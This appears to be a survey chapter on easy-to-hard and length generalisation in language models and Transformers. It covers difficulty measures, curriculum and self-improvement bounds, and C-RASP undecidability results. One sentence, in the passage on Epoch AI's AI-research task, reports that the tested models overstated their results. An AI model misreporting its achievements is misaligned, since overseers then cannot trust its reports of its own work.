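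The lenient score rules out the explanation that the best models cannot answer these questions. The strict score reveals failures that an ordinary average hides, including when a model solves one version of a task but fails another that a person would consider equivalent. Neither score shows whether the failed versions were far from the training data. A model can also be inconsistent on familiar inputs, and versions that look alike to a person may differ in ways that affect a network's output.

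The exam included a question family only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got its original question wrong at least once in four tries. This excludes questions that every model already answers reliably, so the failure rate is probably higher than on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) did not use model performance when establishing that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions. It still found consistent weaknesses in visual perception, so the weakness doesn't come only from selecting questions that had already caused errors.

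## Easy-to-hard generalisation

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the test problems are harder than the training problems, as when a model trained on school mathematics is tested on research mathematics. Other distribution shifts need not make the task harder. For example, slides from a new hospital may look different from the training slides without making tumours more difficult to find.

Problems can be ordered by difficulty, whereas data from different hospitals has no natural order. A developer can therefore test how far beyond the hardest training problems a model still succeeds, or train it on one difficulty level after another.

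Hard problems also differ from a new hospital's slides in that reliable labels may not exist. A pathologist can label the slides about as reliably as any others, so a developer who worries about that hospital can pay for a few labels. But nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite an estimate that people with a PhD, or studying for one, get up to 40% of the questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics.

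No bound in the earlier sections covers this case without a further assumption. The weight ratio, for example, is zero if every test problem is harder than any in training. If a model succeeds anyway, its success must come from its inductive bias, its pre-training or some way of checking answers to hard problems.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Related work studies supervisors who are weaker than the model and make some mistakes when labelling hard problems. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong language model on a weaker model's labels to see whether it could do better than those labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with a setting in which people label easy problems reliably and provide questions without answers for hard ones.

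If a schoolteacher supervises a model by marking its attempts at research mathematics, and gets 30% of the marks wrong, the model may learn her mistakes. If she marks only school problems instead, her marks will be right, but the model may learn nothing that helps with research.

Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, using high-school and college science questions and assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

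### Measures of difficulty

School grade is the simplest measure of a question's difficulty. ARC, a set of American science questions, covers grades 3 to 8, and MMLU separates high-school from college questions. But a grade reflects when schools teach a topic, and a language model doesn't learn topics in that order.

Another measure is the number of reasoning steps in a written solution. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, solutions have between 2 and 11 steps. The count depends on the solution someone happened to write, and a single step can be hard. (Input length is a rough measure too.)

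Model loss can replace human judgement as a measure of a question's difficulty. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned small models on increasing amounts of data and, for each question, averaged the probability the models gave to the correct answer. A low average means the question is hard for those models, though it may be easy for a different model.

Item response theory uses the answers of many models at once. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and

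$$\Pr[\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A model with ability 1 correctly answers 73% of questions of difficulty 0 but only 12% of questions of difficulty 3. A model with ability 3 correctly answers 95% and 50%, respectively. Researchers estimate these abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

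If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty ranking as sorting the questions by the share of models that got them wrong. It also assumes this ranking is the same for every model, although one model may struggle with geometry and another with counting. A question with a mistake in its answer key will look very hard, because good models' correct answers are marked wrong.

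### Networks that compute for longer

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on a small maze as on a large one. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They trained each network on easy problems with a fixed number of repetitions, then allowed more repetitions on hard problems.

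One task was to report, at each position in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Recurrent networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 25% to 35% of 40-digit strings without extra repetitions, compared with 22% to 25% for ordinary networks of the same depth. With extra repetitions, the recurrent networks solved over 90%. Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes, and over 70% with five more repetitions.

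They also used chess puzzles with difficulty ratings from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle and updates both ratings, much as item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together. Again, recurrent networks trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 did better on harder puzzles when they computed for longer.

These networks had apparently learned a step that they could repeat. On the strings, their answers settled from the first digit to the last, as they would for a person working in order. Many research problems need an idea that repeating a school method would never supply. *DART* (2026) keeps the recurrent architecture but changes the training, arguing that the main obstacle is that invalid solutions far outnumber valid ones.

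### Easy examples for a pre-trained model

Hase and colleagues asked how much hard training data matters if the model has already been through pre-training. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one trained on easy examples, one trained on hard examples and one with no examples. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provide:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

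If accuracy on hard questions is 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard examples.

The share was usually between 70% and 100% for Llama-2-70b with eight or ten examples in the prompt. It stayed high across four datasets, six human measures of difficulty and the loss-based measure. Hase and colleagues also trained models on 160 examples and got mostly similar results, though easy-to-hard transfer on GSM8K looked weaker.

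Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the researchers suggest that the examples prompt the model to use knowledge from pre-training, and that this works at any level of difficulty. They tried trivially simple examples in the same format and found that performance depended on the examples' difficulty, so the format alone doesn't explain the result. They could not check whether the test questions were in the pre-training data.

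The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. For college science questions, examples from grade 8 recovered 74% of the gap and examples from grade 3 recovered 57%. Recovering 57% with grade 3 science is still a lot, but the decline suggests that the result may not extend to research problems.

### Ten levels of difficulty

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, published in March 2026, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues tested transfer on a finer scale. They collected the answers of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard and used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of every question in six datasets.

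| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. As a check, they tested newer models that had not been used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy fell from each bin to the next harder one.

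The estimates agreed poorly with human measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the correlation for reasoning steps in MATH was −0.08, and longer answers in MMLU-Pro were associated with easier questions (−0.28). Questions from each school grade were spread roughly evenly over the ten bins.

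Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each model on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on the next few bins, but the benefit disappeared by about the middle of the scale. When the training and test bins were far apart, fine-tuning often left the model worse than before.

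Transfer from hard to easy was no better than transfer from easy to hard. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on very hard problems is also reliable on simple ones.

Qwen models transferred moderately well across GSM8K's difficulty levels, but Llama models mostly did not. On ARC, training on almost any difficulty bin left accuracy unchanged in every test bin. This may be weak evidence about transfer, since fine-tuning may have been unable to improve accuracy at any level.

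The experiment has no result for training and testing on different questions from the same bin, so we can't tell how much improvement was possible at each level. This makes the fading harder to interpret, as do the small bins, which range from about 75 questions in MuSR to about 1,200 in MMLU-Pro. Still, the same pattern appeared across several models and datasets, which would be surprising if it were only noise.

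### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check that 3 and 7 have sum 10 and product 21, one only has to add and multiply. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator on easy problems and used it to guide a model on hard ones. The evaluator, also called a reward model, scores each step of a solution, the final answer or both.

The experiments used the MATH dataset, whose problems have human-assigned difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Problems at levels 1 to 3 came with solutions, while those at levels 4 and 5 came without them. The model attempted questions from all five levels, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce solutions that the evaluator scored highly. The following percentages are for models with 7 billion parameters.

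| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions from levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The last model beat the one that learned from solutions to hard problems, but nearly all its improvement was on easy problems. Judging by the percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, and reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 42. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm reduced that number to 28.

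The evidence from programming is stronger. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose the best of 16 programs written by a model with 34 billion parameters. This raised the share of fully correct programs from 3.3% to 10.7% on 300 interview-level exercises, and from 0% to 3% on 100 competition problems. So an evaluator can help with problems harder than those it was trained on, at least when the model already produces some correct solutions.

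### Training on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a training set a developer should use when labelling is expensive. They measured difficulty by how often the model solved each problem before training. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the easiest tenth.

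The reason is their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

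If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the group has $G$ independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight answers has a 99% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both right and wrong answers. The chance is 15% at a success rate of 98% or 2%, and below 1% at a success rate of one in a thousand. The hardest GSM8K problems worked well because the model could sometimes solve them. During training, 34% of the groups from the hardest tenth were mixed, compared with 4% from the easiest tenth. The model would learn nothing from a set of research problems that it never solves.

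The title's claim is also stronger than the results justify. A random tenth of GSM8K raised the same model's accuracy by 29.5 points, and for Phi-4, a larger model, the random tenth was only about one point behind the hardest tenth. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained 36 to 40 points from every subset, which suggests that much of the improvement came from something the model could learn from any of them, perhaps the expected answer format. The lesson may be to avoid training on problems the model has already mastered.

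These gains were measured on the whole GSM8K test set, not just its hard problems. To test transfer to harder problems, Pikus and colleagues used 15 questions from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, and gave the model eight tries at each. Training on the hardest tenth raised the score from five questions (33.3%) to six (40%).

### Why these studies disagree

The four studies of language models differ in almost every choice that could matter.

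| Study | Who judges difficulty | Training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Examples in the prompt, or 160 for training | Share of the benefit of hard examples |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Accuracy, by level and overall |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model itself | Reinforcement learning | Gain on the whole test set |
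| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of other models | Fine-tuning on one of ten bins | Gain in each of the other bins |

Studies can disagree simply because they measure success differently. Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly before training, 42% after training on easy questions and 42.5% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would report that training on easy questions achieved 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of two percentage points, which looks like weak transfer.

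Kordi and colleagues emphasise the choice of difficulty scale. If human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, the questions people find easy are close to a random mix of those models find easy, medium and hard. Training on them and testing on questions people find hard would then be much like an ordinary same-distribution test, so good results would be unsurprising. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that models do worse on questions people find harder, and they also found high recovery with a loss-based measure of difficulty.

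The training method probably also matters. A few examples in a prompt can draw on the model's existing skills without damaging them, because they don't change its parameters. Five passes over a hundred or so written answers may train the model to use a style of answer that suits it less well than its own, which could explain why fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, but it needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require varying the difficulty scale and the training method separately on the same models and questions.

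### Improving one level at a time

If transfer weakens as problems get further from the training data, a developer might train on slightly harder problems in each round. In iterative self-improvement, a model answers questions, a checker discards the wrong answers and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove conditions under which this process has a guarantee.

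Suppose the model has accuracy $x$ and answers $n$ questions, so about $xn$ answers survive the check. Fine-tuning on them is an ordinary learning problem, and its bound has the classical form, with a penalty that shrinks as the square root of the number of examples. Leaving out two small corrections, the guaranteed accuracy after one round is

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{k}{\sqrt{x}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

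Here $\Pi$ is the class of possible models, assumed finite, and $\delta$ is again the permitted probability of failure. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how even the model's success rate must be across questions. On almost every question, the success rate must be at least $c$ times its average.

With $k = 0.2$, a model that starts at 10% accuracy is guaranteed 37% after one round, 67% after two and 76% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. It rises because a more accurate model produces more correct answers to train on, which makes the next model more accurate. A model that starts below about 4% produces too few correct answers, and the guarantee falls to zero. A model that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 79% after one round. With four times as many questions, $k$ is 0.1 and the guarantee rises from any starting point between about 1% and 89%.

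The condition on $c$ excludes some natural cases. If half the questions are school problems that the model always solves and half are research problems that it never solves, no useful $c$ exists.

Liu and colleagues model a curriculum as one round of training on each of several difficulty levels, and compare it with training on an even mixture of all levels in every round. Starting with easy questions yields more correct answers early on. However, the curriculum has little advantage if the levels are nearly the same, and too few answers pass the check if the next level is much harder. Its guarantee therefore compares best with the mixture's when difficulty increases in moderate steps. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of questions, below which the advantage quickly disappears.

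All these results compare lower bounds, so a curriculum with a better guarantee won't necessarily produce a better model. But the experiments mostly agree with the theory. On finding shortest paths in networks, a small Llama model did best when its accuracy on the first level was roughly 1.15 to 1.4 times its accuracy on the second. The curriculum began to beat the mixture at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

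On GSM8K, three rounds of self-improvement without a curriculum raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 30.7% with 2,400 questions per round, but lowered it to 23.5% with 600. The effect of a curriculum varied across ten kinds of mathematics problem. The best curriculum beat a mixture of difficulty levels by 17 points on sums with several additions and subtractions, but a strict sequence of easy, medium and hard scored 6.6 points below the mixture on finding the nearest whole number to a root. In nine of the ten cases, the best schedule included problems of every level in each round.

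The final test contained only levels that also appeared in training, so neither the theory nor the experiments cover problems beyond the hardest training level. The method needs no worked solutions at any level, but it needs a reliable checker and a model that sometimes succeeds. To train a model on a research problem, a developer would first need a series of intermediate problems that raises the model's success rate on the research problem above zero.

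### The same procedure in another form

A problem can also change in form without becoming harder. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. If boiling eggs takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5 and mixing them afterwards takes 2, the salad takes 12 minutes. The total time is that of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. They wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph (a list of steps and the links between them) and as code.

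Models trained on graphs or code became good at that form, but most improved little or not at all on the English version, and some got worse. Given an English problem, one model trained on graphs added up all the times, which would give 17 minutes for the salad. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also trained models on the simpler problems in one form and tested them on more complex ones in the same form. Every training method except the most basic one improved accuracy on the harder problems. They conclude that these models find transfer between representations more difficult than transfer from easy to hard problems. However, the two kinds of transfer aren't measured on a common scale, and adding a few steps to a problem may be a much smaller change for a model than switching from code to English.

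Reinforcement learning on graphs and then on English gave 78.2% accuracy on English problems, compared with 69.8% for the same amount of training on English alone and 43.1% for English followed by graphs. This suggests that graph training taught the model something useful, but that the model needed English examples before it could apply what it had learned to English problems. A model trained on formal proofs may similarly need practice with problems in ordinary mathematical prose.

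### Open problems and new training methods

Training data cannot contain the solution to a problem that is still open. In late 2026, AI models solved several well-known open problems. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns quantities such as the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations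 that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The best lower bound for the permanent of an $m$-by-$m$ matrix had stood at about $m^2 \log m$ operations for more than forty years, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays the view of Cambridge researcher Tom Gur that the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques.

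These models therefore found new solutions rather than recalling known ones. We can't tell how far they went beyond their training, because the companies have not disclosed it. The training may have included many research-level problems with machine-checked proofs, in which case the step from those problems to these could have been moderate. "Open for 47 years" is also a human measure of difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues found that human measures predict model difficulty poorly on ordinary test questions. We also can't estimate a success rate without knowing how many problems the models tried.

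In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The company Prime Intellect gave agents a similar task without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones. Some models were much better than others, however, at choosing and running experiments.

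The checker may explain part of the contrast. Lean either accepts or rejects each proof, so a model can try many approaches, and its developers can train it on the successes. Testing a training method requires an expensive experiment with noisy results, and the models in Epoch AI's test overstated what they had achieved. The systems also differed. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came from an unreleased research model, and stronger models have appeared since those in Epoch AI's main comparison.

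Undisclosed training also makes failures harder to interpret. If a model fails to invent a method, the task may have been too far from its training problems, or the model may have had too few experiments to distinguish a good idea from a lucky result. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models had already learned of the human method, so their improvement may not show that they were better at inventing one.

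## Length generalisation

Length generalisation is the most exactly defined kind of extrapolation. Researchers can measure length by counting, for example, the digits in a sum, whereas they disagree about what makes a problem difficult. They can also generate correct examples of any length, and train a small network from scratch so that they know exactly what data it was trained on.

### Adding longer numbers

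In an early study, Nogueira and colleagues found that T5's accuracy at addition depended heavily on how they wrote the numbers. With 1,000 training examples in ordinary notation, it scored zero on sums with numbers of up to five digits, although the training and test numbers had the same maximum length. When they wrote each digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy was close to 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits.

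The place values did not make the skill carry over to longer numbers. After training on up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero on the 20-digit test. Training on numbers of up to 50 digits and testing on 60 worked better, but unevenly:

| Parameters | Answer written from the first digit | Answer written from the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0% |
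| 220 million | 86.2% | 0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

All these models scored at least 99.8% when their training numbers also had up to 60 digits. Three of the four models failed almost completely when writing the last digit first, even though this order should be easier because each step requires only two digits and a carry.

More data did not help beyond a certain point. The 770-million-parameter model, trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60, scored between 20% and 50% whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million. A different random seed for the training data could change its accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy on the training lengths always reached 100%, so a same-distribution test would not have shown the low accuracy on longer numbers or the variation between seeds.

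A model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits skipped part of the middle of its answer to a 60-digit sum. It wrote the place values in order from 10e60 to 10e38, jumped to 10e27, and then continued in order to the end. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same skipping across model sizes and training lengths, but could not explain it.

### Short programs as a predictor

Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. For example, they can learn to copy strings longer than those they trained on, but they often fail if the strings contain repeated parts. Researchers therefore looked for a property of the task that would predict whether a transformer would generalise to longer inputs.

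A Transformer's main operation is attention, in which each position in a string collects a weighted average of information from other positions (in a language model, from itself and earlier positions). The number of layers does not depend on the string's length. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a Transformer. Hattie Zhou and colleagues then proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which says that Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short program in a restricted version of RASP can solve. The restrictions limit how programs can use positions, because a rule about the 15th symbol may work throughout training but be useless at the 20th.

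Nobody could prove the conjecture as it stood, because RASP-L had no complete formal definition. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with a version of C-RASP, or "counting RASP". At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. Take the strings of a's followed by equally many b's, on which Reizinger and colleagues trained their models. A C-RASP program can recognise them with two checks:

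- at every a, the number of b's so far is 0;
- at the end, the number of a's equals the number of b's.

The program is the same for six letters as for six million.

Some simple tasks, such as parity and flip-flop, have no such program. In the parity task, a model must determine whether a string contains an even number of a's. In the flip-flop task, it must recall which of two settings was chosen last, ignoring any irrelevant symbols since. Transformers usually fail on longer versions of both. But the recurrent networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues solved longer parity strings when they computed for longer, so the difficulty depends on both the task and the architecture.

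In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) used the theory to predict which plans a Transformer can learn to check. Suppose a plan lists actions that put coloured balls into an empty bag or take them out, and we want to know whether the bag contains red at the end. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't, counting is enough, because red is in the bag exactly when additions of red outnumber removals. Without those rules, a plan might add red three times and then remove all of it at once. The answer then depends on the last action involving red, so this is the flip-flop task.

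They proved that plans of the first kind always have a suitable program and that some of the second kind do not. Their experimental results matched the proofs. They also extended C-RASP to plans that include more objects than any training plan. Predictions like these follow from the rules of the task alone, so AISI's complaint that most explanations of out-of-distribution failures come after the fact does not apply to them.

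### Learning in the limit

To connect programs with networks, Huang and colleagues define a limit Transformer, a mathematical object that works like a Transformer but accepts inputs of any length. Its position vectors repeat after a fixed period, and any other effect of position depends only on the distance between two symbols and vanishes beyond a fixed distance.

They then idealise training. For each $n$, the learner considers the Transformers that can read $n$ symbols and match the target function on every input of length up to $n/2$, and picks one whose complexity is almost as low as possible. The complexity score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on far-apart positions.

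If some limit Transformer expresses the target function, then there is a length $N_0$ such that, for every $n > N_0$, the Transformer chosen using training inputs of length up to $n/2$ is correct on all inputs of length up to $n$. The converse also holds, provided the complexity of the chosen Transformers stays below some fixed bound. The proof relies on this bound because it leaves only finitely many algorithms that the chosen Transformers can implement. Every incorrect algorithm makes a mistake on some string, so once the training data include such a string for each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

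The theorem proves that $N_0$ exists but gives no value for it, so $N_0$ could be 20 or 20 billion. Guarantees of this type go back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on identification in the limit. Gold's learner goes through a list of possible rules and returns the first one that fits all the data so far. If the true rule is number 1,000 on the list, each wrong rule before it conflicts with some string, and once the learner has seen those strings, it returns a correct rule from then on. But the learner cannot detect that it has reached this point, because even a rule it has returned a million times may be wrong and may conflict with the next string.

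*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) points out that Gold's result covers almost any class of rules that a computer can list, including many on which Transformers fail in practice. A theory that explains those failures has to specify how long the training strings must be.

### Length complexity

Chen and colleagues define the length complexity of a class as the shortest length that is enough to tell apart any two different rules in it. If $|f|$ is the size of the smallest description of $f$, the length complexity for rules of size at most $c$ is

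$$N(c) = \max_{\substack{f \neq g \\ |f|,\,|g| \le c}} \ \min\{\text{length of } x : f(x) \neq g(x)\}.$$

A finite automaton makes a good small example. It reads a string one symbol at a time, remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, and answers yes or no according to its final state. Take automata with at most two states, and strings that contain only the letter a. The automaton either stays in its first state for ever, moves to the second and stays there, or alternates between them. With the possible choices of which states mean "yes", this gives six different rules:

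| Rule | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Always no | no | no | no | no |
| Only the empty string | yes | no | no | no |
| Every string except the empty one | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Even length | yes | no | yes | no |
| Odd length | no | yes | no | yes |

Lengths 0 and 1 are not enough. A learner that has seen "yes" at length 0 and "no" at length 1 can't tell "only the empty string" from "even length". The answer at length 2 separates them, and it separates the other confusable pair too, so the length complexity is 2. After seeing the three strings of lengths 0, 1 and 2, the learner knows the answer for a string of any length.

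This works only because the learner knows two states are enough. A three-state automaton can reject strings of length 1 and accept all others, which agrees with "even length" up to length 2 but differs at length 3. For automata with at most $c$ states, Chen and colleagues show that strings of length $2c - 2$ always suffice, so ten states require at most 18 symbols.

The same bound applies to checking addition. Someone who checks a written sum column by column from the right need only remember one of three things: there is no carry, there is a carry, or there has already been a mistake. Three states give $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$, so a learner limited to rules with at most three states could find the rule for sums of any length from sums of at most four digits. It would need every possible sum of that size, labelled right or wrong, which is about a trillion examples. T5 was trained on sums of up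 to 15 digits and still failed at 20, but nothing in its training favoured three-state rules.

No learner can do better than the length complexity in the worst case. If two rules of size at most $c$ agree on every training string, any guess is wrong for one of them. A learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with the data achieves this optimum. Once it has seen all strings up to length $N(c)$, every wrong rule that is as simple as the true one, or simpler, has already made a mistake. (The definition needs only some measure of size that leaves finitely many inputs below any limit, so in principle it could use a measure other than length.)

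### When a bound is computable

For any fixed $c$ there are only finitely many rules, so $N(c)$ is always finite. But to know how long the training strings must be, a developer needs a way to compute $N(c)$, or at least an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when a computer can decide, for any two descriptions, whether they are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer on every string.

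For one direction, suppose a program computes an upper bound on $N(c)$. To decide whether two descriptions are equivalent, we compute the bound for the larger one and compare the two descriptions on all strings up to that length. If they agree on all of these strings, they are equivalent.

Conversely, suppose we can decide equivalence. We list all descriptions of size at most $c$ and test each pair for equivalence. For each pair that is not equivalent, we try longer and longer strings until the answers differ, which must happen eventually. The greatest length we needed is $N(c)$. Without the equivalence test, we might search forever on an equivalent pair.

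Context-free grammars, which linguists and programmers use to describe nested phrases, show that one kind of guarantee can hold without the other. Gold's learner identifies these grammars in the limit, but no computable bound exists because no algorithm decides whether two of them are equivalent.

### No computable bound for two layers

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that C-RASP has no computable bound either. They showed that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string. This is a special case of deciding whether two programs are equivalent, because a program that accepts nothing is equivalent to one that rejects every string.

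The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. David Hilbert posed the problem in 1900, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string exactly when the string encodes a solution.

They first break the equation into small steps of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$, and represent each number by how often a letter occurs. The first two forms are easy, since C-RASP can compare counts and sums of counts. It has no operation that multiplies two counts, but it can check a string that lays out the multiplication in blocks. For $3 \times 2 = 6$, the string is

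$$\texttt{xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY}$$

where the spaces are only for the reader. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks the order of the letters, and that y and Y alternate. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal in number. Together, these conditions force each block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the product.

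The full program joins the strings for all the steps with a separator and requires each variable to have the same count wherever it appears. An algorithm that could tell whether such a program accepts at least one string would also solve Hilbert's problem. The program counts positions that themselves satisfy a counting condition and nests no deeper, so two layers are enough. One type of Transformer has exactly the power of C-RASP, so the result also covers it. Its attention is precise enough to take account of every position, however long the string.

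Telling two short programs apart can require enormous strings. For example, a program of a few lines can encode the equation $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$, and a string that lays out $x^2$ in unary has more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ letters. A learner that had seen only shorter strings could not distinguish this program from one that always answers no. We can compute the solution of this equation, but no computable function of an equation's size bounds the smallest solution for all solvable equations.

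This is a worst-case result, so a learner may still find the right rule for addition, or for a's and b's, from short strings. But no one can compute, from the size of the program alone, a training length that is always enough. Chen and colleagues had earlier found computable bounds for simpler programs. For programs with one layer, the required length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a bound for some two-layer programs, but these can't contain conditions with a constant, such as "the a's never outnumber the b's by more than 4".

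### Fixed precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. If a Transformer rounds to a fixed precision inside attention as well as outside it, it can attend to only a fixed number of positions, however long the string is. It can still check whether a string contains at least five a's, but it can't check whether a's outnumber b's in strings of arbitrary length.

Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of these Transformers is exponential in the model's size. They translate the model into a logical formula that can refer to other positions only through statements about what happened earlier. The formula may be exponentially longer than the model's description, but if such a formula accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's length.

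No better bound is possible in general. The rule "at least $2^p$ a's" takes only about $p$ bits to write down, yet it gives the same answer as "always no" on every string with fewer than $2^p$ letters. For $p = 32$, $2^p$ is more than four billion.

The guarantee assumes very favourable conditions. The learner knows an upper limit on the size of the target, sees the right answer for every string up to the required length, and fits all of them perfectly. A two-letter alphabet gives more than $10^{90}$ strings of length 300. Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is hard under these conditions, it should be harder still in ordinary training on limited data.

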